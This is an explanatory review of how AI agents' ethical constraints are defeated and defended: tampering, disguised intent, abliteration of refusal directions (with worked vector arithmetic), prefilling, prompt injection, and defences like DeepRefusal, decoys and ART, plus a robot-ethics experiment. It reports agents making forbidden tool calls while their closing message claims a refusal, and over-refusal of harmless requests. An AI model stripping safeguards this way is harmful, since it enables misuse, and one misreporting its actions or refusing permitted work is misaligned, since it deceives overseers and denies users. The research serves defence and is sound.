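# Protecting AI agents from tampering with their ethical constraints and from disguised harmful goals

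## Where an agent's constraints sit and how they can be defeated

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a terminal, an email account or a file system. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, but other software immediately executes the commands an agent outputs, so a harmful request can lead to a sent message or a completed payment before anyone reviews it. Developers therefore give agents constraints, meaning anything that makes an agent decline or limit a harmful action. Someone who wants an agent to do harmful work can remove its constraints, or leave them in place and disguise the purpose of the task.

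### The agent loop

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean an ordinary chat model with tool descriptions added to its input and no separate planner or memory. A program around the model, which developers call a harness, runs a loop. The model reads the text so far and writes either a message or a structured request to call a tool. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the text and passes the longer text back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a call.

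*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test tasks for agents, includes a harmless errand that shows the loop. A user asks the agent to find the website of the UK consular office and report a lost passport by email, and supplies a name, a date of birth and a birthplace. The model plans to find an address first, since it needs one to send the email. It calls a search tool, and the harness returns a list of sites. It picks one and calls a tool that fetches the page, which contains a contact address. Then it writes the email, calls the sending tool, receives a confirmation and tells the user that the report has been sent.

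Each tool call depends on the result of the previous one, and nothing in the loop checks whether the task is ethical. The harmful counterpart of this task in AgentHarm, ordering a forged passport, follows the same sequence of a search, a web page and an email.

### Four places for a constraint

A language-model agent's ethical constraints generally come from several mechanisms, often controlled by different people, rather than from a single "conscience function" that weighs right and wrong and can veto everything else. These mechanisms sit in four places.

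One place an agent's constraints sit is the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests, and this behaviour, called refusal, is present in every copy of the weights. In many models, refusal depends partly on a single direction in the internal activations, which an attacker can suppress, although it is not a separate module that can be switched off.

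Written instructions and permission settings form another layer of constraints. An agent's operator writes a system prompt, which comes before the user's messages, and settings determine which tools the agent may call and when it must ask a person first. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service than with no system prompt. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models with three versions of the instructions: neutral, safety-minded, and encouraging tool use. Across the three versions, the share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and by 57 in the most affected.

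They also tested a permission check, a program that inspects each call and blocks the forbidden ones. All six models then leaked less personal information, but they attempted forbidden calls just as often as before. The added protection came from the blocking, so it lasts only as long as nobody edits the rules. The researchers were testing their own software, which is a reason to replicate the result.

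Classifiers and monitors are separate from the model that does the work. A classifier sorts text into allowed and disallowed, and a monitor tracks an agent's actions and can flag or stop them. For commercial models, both usually run on the provider's servers, where users can't modify them.

The last place constraints sit is in the provider's account rules, which cover acceptable use, identity checks and the power to close an account. These rules concern the customer more than any one request. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading closed developers as relying on a mixture of training, content classifiers and enforcement of use policies. A provider that serves the model itself can also patch or withdraw it when something goes wrong.

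### Removing a constraint and deceiving it

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations, or an agent's settings and files, so that a constraint stops working. Afterwards the attacker can state the harmful goal openly. Misrepresented intent means giving the agent a false account of what its work is for, or no account at all. The constraint still works, and would stop the request if the attacker described it honestly. The operators of one espionage campaign, for example, told an agent it was doing defensive security work. An attacker can also split a harmful goal into subtasks that each look harmless, which researchers call a decomposition attack.

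Tampering and misrepresented intent require different remedies. To protect against tampering, the defender has to make the constraint hard to remove or keep it where the attacker cannot reach it. Even a tamper-proof refusal does not protect against misrepresented intent, because many tasks are dual-use (they serve both legitimate and harmful ends) and the agent cannot determine the purpose from the request alone.

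How much an attacker can tamper with depends on access.

| Attacker's access | Trained refusal | Instructions and permissions | Classifiers and monitors | Account rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, on the attacker's own machine | Can remove it by further training or by altering activations | Writes them | Can switch them off or never install them | No provider account to close |
| A provider's fine-tuning service | Can weaken it through the training examples | Can write the parts open to customers | Out of reach; the provider can also screen the training data | Out of reach |
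| The files around an agent | Out of reach | Can rewrite them | Can disable those that run from the same files | Out of reach |
| Conversation only | Can only mislead it | Can only mislead the agent about them | Can only mislead them | Can only give false details |

Fine-tuning, in the second row, is further training of a finished model on new examples. On the top row, Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of downloadable text models to disable their safeguards. They argue that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and further training of the model, so resistance to tampering can only make the job more laborious. A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters anyone can download and alter. They note too that several demonstrations of tampering used fine-tuning services, so keeping the weights private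 does not by itself protect trained refusal.

Anyone with an account is in the position described in the bottom row. That attacker can't tamper with anything and has to rely on misrepresentation or on wording that avoids a refusal.

### Counting the failures

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or tasks that a system carries out under attack. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests or sessions that a safeguard wrongly flags as harmful. Over-refusal occurs when the agent itself wrongly treats a legitimate request as harmful. Gupta and colleagues measure it as the share of benign prompts that a model declines. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on long tasks, also includes needless restrictions that seriously impair a permitted task.

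Suppose a provider handles 10,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious. A monitor that catches 80% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest lets 20 attacks through and interrupts 99 honest users. If the provider tightens the monitor so that it catches 95% and wrongly flags 5%, only 5 attacks get through, but 495 honest users are interrupted and only about one in six flagged sessions is malicious. The change stops 15 more attacks and interrupts 396 more honest users. Because honest sessions vastly outnumber malicious ones, even a low false positive rate can overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

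Deployed models show the same trade-off. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also over-refused more. A developer faces this trade-off when adjusting a given system's refusal threshold, but systems also differ in how well they tell the cases apart. In results that Asif and colleagues call preliminary, Claude Opus 4.6 completed prohibited actions in 4% of runs and over-refused in 17%, compared with 7% and 10% for Llama-3.3-70B. Mistral Large 3 did worse than either model on both measures, at 58% and 33%.

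An attack success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. VentureBeat reviewed Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 under prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

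### Why refusals learned in chat weaken in long tasks

The best models have little room left to improve on single requests. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on Anthropic's test of plainly violating requests, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. AgentHarm was an early attempt to measure whether models behave as well when they have tools and a long task to do.

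Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, from fraud to harassment, and expanded them to 440 by adding hints or leaving out details. Each task requires two to eight different simulated tools. Agents get credit for the steps they complete, so one that agrees to help but does the job badly scores low. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the tasks in the public test set and Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1%. They also rewrote a subset of the tasks as similar requests that a chatbot could answer in one reply. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these chat requests and 50.0% of the agent versions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%. These models are long out of date and the paired requests were only similar, so the comparison suggests a gap between chat and agent refusals but doesn't isolate its cause.

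*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the setting. The researchers gave eight open-weight models the same AgentHarm requests and changed the setting in stages. In plain conversation, the models refused between 72.5% and 99.8% of the harmful requests. A system prompt that cast the model as an agent, with no tools attached, changed little. Showing the model the relevant tools lowered refusal in all eight, even when it was told to answer in ordinary prose. Adding an instruction to act lowered refusal to between 9.6% and 79.4%. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%.

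The models' activations suggest that they still detect harm when tools are present. A simple readout of those activations, fitted on conversations alone, ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time in the tool setting. But with tools present, the harm signal had to be considerably stronger before the model refused. Some of the measured gap may come from the scoring, since Rodríguez and colleagues used a judging model for conversation and counted actual tool calls for the rest. They also turned reasoning modes off where they could, and they cannot say which stage of training produces the effect.

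Other teams have used different tests and also found a gap between what models refuse in chat and what they do with tools. Gupta and colleagues tested five open-weight models and found that, depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. Command R 7B had the 10% rate because it rarely called tools, not because it was especially careful. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut the figure from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B.

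Cartagena and Teixeira also recorded runs in which the agent declined the request in its closing message after it had already made the forbidden call. Anyone who read only the closing message would have counted these runs as refusals. Under safety-minded instructions there were 219 of them, a small share of the study's 17,420 runs, but they occurred in all six models.

Anthropic has noticed the problem in its own products, concluding that its standard alignment training was "likely less effective in GUI settings", where the model operates a graphical interface (quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*).

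A long context can also weaken an agent's constraints. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, attributes part of the drop in refusals during tool use to dilution, meaning that the original request makes up a smaller share of the model's input as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer restored some of the lost refusals, which fits that explanation.

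Asif and colleagues tested 13 models in conversations averaging 14.7 turns, some with a simulated attacker who adjusted each message to the agent's last reply. GPT-4o completed a prohibited action in 5% of runs cut off after one turn and in 22% of full runs. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 0% and 2%. Part of the rise occurs because longer runs offer more chances to fail. But GPT-4o's rate in full runs was only 11% when the attacker could not see the agent's replies, so adapting to those replies also makes the attack more effective.

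Long tasks do not always favour the attacker. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients (2026)*, a study of agents that operate phones, found that an agent may accept a task at the first step and refuse partway through. Tests that stop at the first step therefore undercount refusals. Four of the open models in the study never refused. The commercial agents recognised overtly malicious tasks but largely missed covert ones, including some with severe consequences.

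In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), coding agents controlled robot arms, and no model declined a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded episode. Attack success ranged from 72%, for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, to 94%, for the same model at high effort. These rates combine malicious requests, planted instructions and robustness tests, so they don't measure refusal alone. On just the malicious requests, Astra at high effort reached 100%. When an agent never refuses, the main limit on the harm it does is its own incompetence, which more reasoning reduces.

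## An ethical robot turned competitive and aggressive by a small change

A decade ago, roboticists were building robots with a separate program that compared the robot's possible actions with ethical rules and could overrule the rest of the controller. Language-model agents have no single component that does this. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, worked on several of these robots. In 2014 a BBC interviewer asked him whether anyone who can make an ethical robot can also make an unethical one. Winfield wrote in Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016) that the answer was obviously yes, but that he hadn't realised at the time how easy the change would be.

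Dieter Vanderelst designed an experiment that he and his colleague Alan Winfield reported in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018). They built a robot that helped its user win a simple game. Changing one line of its code made it compete with the user, and changing the same line again made it mislead her.

### How the ethical layer chooses an action

The experiment imitates the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup and a passer-by bets on where it is. Two Nao robots, humanoids 60 cm tall, stood in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two marked positions on the floor that served as buttons. Stepping on the correct button counted as a win and stepping on the other as a loss. A red robot played the human. It was not given the answer and walked towards a button that the researchers had picked for it. The blue robot, its assistant, received the correct answer at the start of each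 trial.

The assistant had an "ethical layer" on top of its ordinary controller. About once a second, this layer listed five things the robot could do and ran a small simulation of each: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. It estimated where the human was going by comparing her direction of movement with the direction of each button. It then extended both robots' paths, and if they came within half a metre of each other, both robots stopped there in the simulation. If the assistant pointed at a button, the simulated human believed it and went to that button.

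Each simulation ended with a predicted position for the human and one for the assistant, and the layer scored both with the same formula:

$$q_{n,j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (d_{n,j} - t)}}$$

Here $n$ is the action, $j$ is either the human ($h$) or the ethical robot ($e$), and $d_{n,j}$ is the predicted final distance from the wrong button. With the paper's settings, $\beta = 10$ and $t = 0.25$, a human or robot predicted to end up on the wrong button scores 0.08, one a quarter of a metre away scores 0.5, and one half a metre away scores 0.92. The formula therefore gives higher scores for staying away from the wrong button, which stands in for avoiding harm.

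The layer then had to combine the two scores into one number for each action. Vanderelst and Winfield used three different rules, all of which are special cases of a weighted sum:

$$q_n = w_h \, q_{n,h} + w_e \, q_{n,e}$$

The ethical robot counts only the human's score ($w_h = 1$, $w_e = 0$). The competitive robot counts only its own ($w_h = 0$, $w_e = 1$). The aggressive robot counts the human's score with a minus sign ($w_h = -1$, $w_e = 0$). In every version, the layer enforces the action with the highest total only if the best and worst totals differ by more than 0.2.

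### Three rules and three behaviours

A toy example with three actions and invented scores shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the human has not yet committed to a button, and that if the assistant takes the correct one first, she is blocked and neither wins nor loses.

| Action | Human's score | Robot's score | Ethical total | Competitive total | Aggressive total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
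| Point to the correct button | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| Walk to the correct button | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Point to the wrong button | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The ethical robot points to the correct button, the competitive robot takes it, and the aggressive robot points to the wrong one. The predictions in the second and third columns are the same for all three robots.

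A smaller change, such as lowering the weight on the human's score from 0.6 to 0.4, can be enough to make the robot compete instead of help. If the human's score has a weight of $w$ and the robot's has a weight of $1 - w$, pointing to the correct button totals $0.5 + 0.4w$ and walking there totals $0.9 - 0.4w$, so the robot helps only while $w$ is above one half.

The minus sign is worse because it reverses the whole ranking, so the layer's first choice becomes whatever it would have judged worst for the human. Better predictions therefore make the altered robot more harmful. The 0.2 threshold offers no protection either, since reversing the sign of every total doesn't change the gap between best and worst.

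The real robots behaved as the formulas imply. When the human headed for the wrong button, the ethical robot waved its arms and pointed to the correct one, and she switched. When she was already heading for the correct button, it did nothing. The competitive robot went to the correct button whatever she did. It blocked her if she was heading there too, and let her carry on if she was heading for the wrong one. The aggressive robot pointed her away from the correct button and stood still when she was already heading for the wrong one. It never went for the correct button because it had nothing to gain by winning.

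Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising". They plot three runs for each combination of robot and starting choice and report no statistics, so the experiment is better read as a demonstration than as a measurement. The "human" was a machine programmed to trust the assistant's advice. A person who kept losing would probably stop listening. The researchers also had full access to their own code, so the experiment shows how little an attacker with that access has to change, but not how hard it is to get access.

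The same harm could also arise in a second way, which the experiment did not test. The assistant learns the correct answer from whoever runs the trial. If that person names the wrong button, the unaltered ethical robot will steer the human away from the winning button and do nothing as she walks to the losing one, just as the aggressive robot did. Its ethical layer would be working perfectly, but with false information. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the case for and against giving machines ethical reasoning, makes the general point that even the best reasoner reaches false conclusions from false premises.

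### The protections that Vanderelst and Winfield considered

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building an ethical robot inevitably also provides the means to build an unethical one. To help or cheat someone, a robot has to know what she wants and predict both what she will do and how she will respond to its actions.

They describe three ways this could go wrong outside the laboratory. First, a manufacturer might build in subtly exploitative behaviour for profit. They cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as a precedent and see no technical remedy, though fear of exposure would deter manufacturers and ethical standards for robot design might help a little. Second, if a robot has adjustable ethics settings, a user or support engineer could move them outside acceptable limits, by mistake or on purpose. They recommend hard-coding the rules instead.

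The danger they take most seriously is hacking, because an intruder can rewrite even hard-coded rules. Their worst case is an attacker who changes the ethics settings of an entire fleet of driverless cars. They accept that cars without explicit ethics can be hacked too, but argue that turning those cars into weapons is much harder. A small number of rules control an explicitly ethical robot's behaviour, so an attacker has less to find and rewrite. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Nobody attacked a robot without an ethical layer to see how much more work it took, and an intruder who can rewrite a car's ethics may well be able to reach its steering.

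They consider two technical protections against hacking. The maker could encrypt the rules or make the robot check them against a secure server before using them. They expect neither to stop a determined attacker, who could steal the keys.

The two versions of the paper differ on what should happen when the server check fails. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), an earlier preprint on the same experiment, proposes disabling the whole robot. In the 2018 version, a failed check disables only the ethical layer, and the robot keeps running. Anyone who can cut the connection can therefore immobilise the robot under the first design, or turn off its ethical layer under the second, without breaking any encryption. Turning off the layer stops the robot from helping people but doesn't make it act maliciously. Which design is better depends on the machine, because a care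 robot can usually stop safely where it is, while a car on a motorway can't.

In the 2016 version, Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots and asked for laws to prevent their misuse. By the 2018 version, they had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots, even with strong governance. "Now I'm not so sure," Winfield wrote of the benefits in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018). The experiment had not changed, but the 2018 version added the argument about hacking, so its stronger conclusion rests more on that argument than on the experiment.

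### The case for a separate module

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had earlier designed a different kind of separate constraint for armed military robots. His "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, sat between the robot's controller and its actuators and compared any proposed use of lethal force with the laws of war and the rules of the mission. In one simulated test, the controller proposed an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked it because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property. Arkin told Robohub that he wanted the architecture to work beyond weapons and that his group had already developed a version for health care.

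Arkin took some account of tampering in his design. Each constraint had a flag that marked it as active or inactive, which let operators override it. Changing the permanent constraints, which encoded the laws of war, required special two-key permission, and another component notified operators of any change to the set. These precautions restrict who may edit the rules and make edits visible to the people in charge, but they don't help if those people are misusing the robot.

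The governor mainly vetoes actions, while Vanderelst and Winfield's layer also chooses them. This difference matters if someone tampers with the robot. If the governor stops working, the robot does whatever its controller proposes, which may be harmful enough, but if the scoring layer has the wrong sign, the robot actively selects harmful actions. Plain vetoes therefore seem safer, but they cannot make a robot step in when someone is about to get hurt. For this reason, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that an ethical layer should be able to propose its own actions. This ability makes the layer more useful, but also gives an attacker more to exploit.

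Cave and colleagues suggest that designers can avoid some of this trouble by relying on fixed limits, which already let many machines behave acceptably without ethical reasoning. A cash machine, for example, requires a valid card and PIN and caps withdrawals. An attacker could remove the cap, but it contains no model of the customer's interests to turn against her. Cave and colleagues think ethical reasoning becomes useful where designers cannot list the situations in advance or write one rule that covers them, as when a care robot must weigh a patient's health against her right to refuse medicine.

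They take the warning about corruptible ethics seriously, and add that a corrupted machine good at explaining itself could persuade people to accept what it does. But they point out that machines without ethical reasoning are already vulnerable to error and corruption, and that adding it might make some of them more resilient. They leave open which effect is larger. One option they mention is for regulators to confine automated moral reasoning to low-risk settings until the answer is known.

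Engineers also have a good reason to keep the constraint in one place. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, acknowledge that designers could spread the ethical layer's work through the rest of the controller, and that human ethical decisions probably come from the same machinery as other decisions. They still follow Arkin in preferring a separate layer, because it can check each action just before the robot carries it out and engineers can examine it separately.

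Researchers have used that second advantage. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield wrote an executable model of an ethical layer. They used model checking, which checks every possible run of a model, to confirm that the layer chose actions that keep humans safe whenever it could. Bremner and colleagues extended the approach to a layer controlling real robots and added a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that logs how the layer reached each decision. An investigator could use such a log to discover that a robot had begun ranking harmful actions first.

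Formal verification covers only the code that the engineers checked, so it doesn't protect against later edits unless something compares the running code with the verified version. It also doesn't check whether the robot's information is true. Bremner and colleagues say they cannot show that an agent always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons. A robot that believed a lie about which button was correct would still pass verification.

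Even so, most of the protections in this debate require the constraint to be in a separate module. An engineer has to know where the rules are before encrypting them, requiring two keys to edit them or proving anything about them. Spreading the constraint through the controller would remove the single line an attacker could change, but also the single place a defender could inspect and lock. It may not make the constraint safer either. Refusal in language models is not a separate module, yet an attacker can weaken it by suppressing a single direction in the activations.

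## Refusal as a direction inside the model, and training that makes it harder to remove

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them many times before it produces each word. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to concepts such as sentiment or topic. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction largely governs refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

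### Measuring and removing the direction

The researchers recorded a model's activations on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and averaged each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

To remove the direction from an activation $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it:

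$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request at (5, 5) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along this direction. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. A harmless request at (2, 0) scores 1.2, and subtracting 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) also brings its score to 0, so this direction no longer separates the two requests. They still differ along the perpendicular direction, which the subtraction doesn't affect.

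The same arithmetic works in reverse. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless request gives (5, 4), which scores 6.2, close to the harmful average of 6.4.

Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from real models, which then answered harmful requests they had previously refused. When the researchers added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The combination of effects indicates that the direction helps cause refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

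Removing the refusal direction, which practitioners call abliteration, deletes one direction out of thousands, so the model keeps most of its other abilities. It needs no further training, so it takes less compute than fine-tuning. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that thousands of models altered this way are already publicly available.

### One direction or several

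Chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful requests in these sets and answer nearly all of the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages could reflect either whether the model has detected harm or whether it is about to refuse.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews the dispute that followed. Some researchers have found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. This fits what Rodríguez and colleagues saw in agents, where the harm signal remained readable after the models became much less likely to refuse. If the two are separate, a model whose refusal has been removed may still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

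Others question whether refusal has only one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging and, in Young's summary, found "concept cones", families of directions whose blends also control refusal. But a 2026 study by Joad and colleagues found that steering a model with distinct refusal directions gave almost the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, whichever direction was used. Work on Llama-3-8B suggests that refusal has one dominant direction and several smaller ones that adjust it, for instance when the model is playing a role.

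A defender needs to know which account is right, because protecting one direction may be enough if it carries nearly all of the refusal, but not if an attacker who fails with that direction can try another. It is also hard to tell from the outside whether a defence has spread refusal across more directions. Young cites a 7B model in which safety training of this kind moved the refusal signal to an earlier stage of processing without spreading it.

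### Training a model to refuse without the direction

One defence removes the direction during training and rewards the model for refusing anyway. An early version, ReFAT, described in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), remeasured the direction every few training steps. According to Young, it cut the success rate of attacks that remove the direction from 53% to 10% on Llama-3-8B.

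In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the direction only once, before training. Their method, DeepRefusal, deletes the direction at randomly chosen points in the model's processing while the model learns from examples of refusals. Some of these examples start with 20 to 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a harmful answer, and the model has to stop and refuse. The model therefore can't rely on the direction being intact or on refusing in its first few words.

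They tested four models with seven to eight billion parameters. Attacks that remove the refusal direction succeeded 92.5% of the time on Llama-3 before the training and 0.2% after it. On Gemma, the success rate fell from 78.9% to zero. On Llama-2, it fell only from 90.4% to 36.9%, well short of the roughly 95% reduction they claim overall. For Mistral, they reported only a variant of the attack that reused a direction measured on another version of the model, and its success rate fell from 94.8% to zero.

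Training took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor. Llama-3 kept its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but dropped from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of conversation. It also refused more harmless requests. The share of borderline harmless requests it wrongly refused rose from 20% when training never deleted the direction to 49.5% when training always deleted it, while the success rate of removal fell from 77.7% to 0%. Xie and colleagues chose a deletion probability of one half, which gave 28.5% wrong refusals. The paper reports two attack success rates for this setting on Llama-3, 0.2% in the main comparison and 3.3% in the test that varied the deletion probability.

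They also tried measuring the direction repeatedly during training, as ReFAT does, and removal still succeeded 75.8% of the time. They found that the remeasured direction was unstable and often failed to control refusal, so the model was being trained to withstand removal of the wrong direction.

### Spreading refusal over a longer answer

Typical refusals are short and formulaic. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this concentrates refusal in one easily removed signal. They used GPT-4o to write 4,289 longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. They then fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary questions and answers.

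After the refusal direction was removed, the original models refused between 13.6% and 20.7% of harmful questions, while the retrained models refused between 90.9% and 96.7%. Retraining itself lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points. Removing the direction damaged the retrained models more than the originals. The retrained version of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost a further 5.2 points on MMLU, compared with 1.3 for the original, which suggests that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other abilities.

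A drawback of this defence is that it makes refusals longer. The overview may also be a weakness, because the model starts discussing the topic before it declines. On a dual-use subject, even a neutral overview might contain something useful to an attacker, and a score based only on whether the model refused would not reflect this.

### Decoys that mislead the measurement

Muhamed and colleagues made the refusal mechanism harder for an attacker to find, without changing the mechanism itself. Their method edits a few of the model's least influential neurons so that harmful requests trigger a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction. This decoy accounts for most of the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, which the attacker uses to measure the refusal direction. An attacker who removes the measured direction therefore mostly removes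 the decoy.

The researchers proved a limit on how far the attacker's direction can overlap with refusal. In the simplest case, let $D$ be the strength of the decoy in the measured difference, $S$ the strength of everything else in it, and $S_R$ the part of $S$ that lies along refusal. If the decoy is exactly at right angles to refusal and $D$ is greater than $S$, then

$$\text{overlap} \le \frac{S_R}{D - S}$$

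An overlap of 1 means the attacker has found the refusal direction exactly, and 0 means the attacker has missed it completely. With a decoy of strength 10, a refusal signal of strength 1, and no other signals, the limit on the overlap is 1/9, or about 0.11. The guarantee applies only to a single measurement, because an attacker who removes the first direction and measures again is working with different activations.

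On Llama-3-8B, the decoys cut the success rate of standard removal from 85.1% to 1.8%. Across five other model families, the rate fell from 66.5–90.7% to 0–8%. The decoys also cut the success rate of an automated weight-editing tool on Llama-3 from 88.7% to 18%. When the attacker repeatedly measured and removed directions, the success rate rose to 65%, compared with 58% against the best competing defence. All the competing defences required retraining.

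The edits take about two minutes per run on one graphics processor, although finding good settings takes several runs. On Llama-3, they lowered the MMLU score by 1.3 points and the MT-Bench score by half a point. The share of borderline harmless requests that the model answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%, but a further correction raised it to 99.2%.

Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has only the defended model and does not fine-tune it. Because of the first assumption, a developer can use the method before release, but it adds little to a model that is already public, since an attacker can download the unprotected version. The method also gives little protection against persuasion. An automated attack that rewords harmful requests still succeeded 36.3% of the time against the defended model.

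Another way to obscure the measurement is to replace the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and adjust the rest of the model to process them correctly. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) reports small gains from this method. Refusal after the refusal direction was removed rose by 14.7 points on Gemma-2-9B and 2.2 points on Llama-3-8B.

### When defences against fine-tuning meet simpler attacks

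Many defences for open-weight models aim to stop harmful fine-tuning instead. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks while the developer trains the model, and SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested both defences against two simpler attacks that involve no training. The attacker either removes the refusal direction or writes the first words of the model's reply, which is called prefilling.

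Removing the refusal direction defeated SEAM. On Llama-3.1-8B, the protected model gave harmful answers to at most 2% of requests before the attack and 73% to 96% afterwards, depending on the test set. With prefilling alone, it gave harmful answers to at most 10% of requests.

TAR held up better. On one test set, removal raised its rate of harmful answers only from 5% to 26%. The paper's tables give inconsistent figures for the other two sets, 62% or 68% for one and 33% or 77% for the other. TAR also seriously damaged the model, lowering its MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4, so some of the model's apparent safety may come from lost ability. All of these harmful-answer rates assume a persistent attacker, because Kuo and colleagues counted removal as successful on a request if any of dozens of variants worked.

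They attribute the failures to an assumption behind defences against fine-tuning, which is that the attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour. But models already pick up a good deal of harmful knowledge in their original training, and refusal only keeps them from sharing it, so an attacker who removes refusal doesn't have to teach the model anything.

### Abliteration-Resistant Tuning

The same researchers proposed Abliteration-Resistant Tuning, or ART, which can be added to other defences. During training, it simulates removal in different parts of the model and picks the version that makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the weights to make those answers unlikely even in the stripped model. With small constants left out, it minimises

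$$-\log \mathrm{CE}_{\text{stripped}}(\text{harmful answers}) + 2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\text{intact}}(\text{refusals})$$

CE is cross-entropy, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to a text. The first term pushes the model without its refusal direction away from harmful answers, and the second keeps the intact model refusing. DeepRefusal instead trains the model to refuse while the direction is missing.

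ART made the refusal direction harder to remove, but removal still worked about half the time or more. Its success rate fell from 93% to 49% on Gemma 3 1B and from 99% to 65% on Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded as often as before, about 77% of the time. Adding ART to TAR gave some protection against both attacks, with success rates of 67% for removal and 43% for fine-tuning.

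The training takes only 200 extra steps for Gemma and 1,000 for Llama. It made Gemma refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none, and slightly worsened its answers. Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first attempt and doubt that any defence can fully succeed while the harmful knowledge stays in the model.

### Testing the defences side by side

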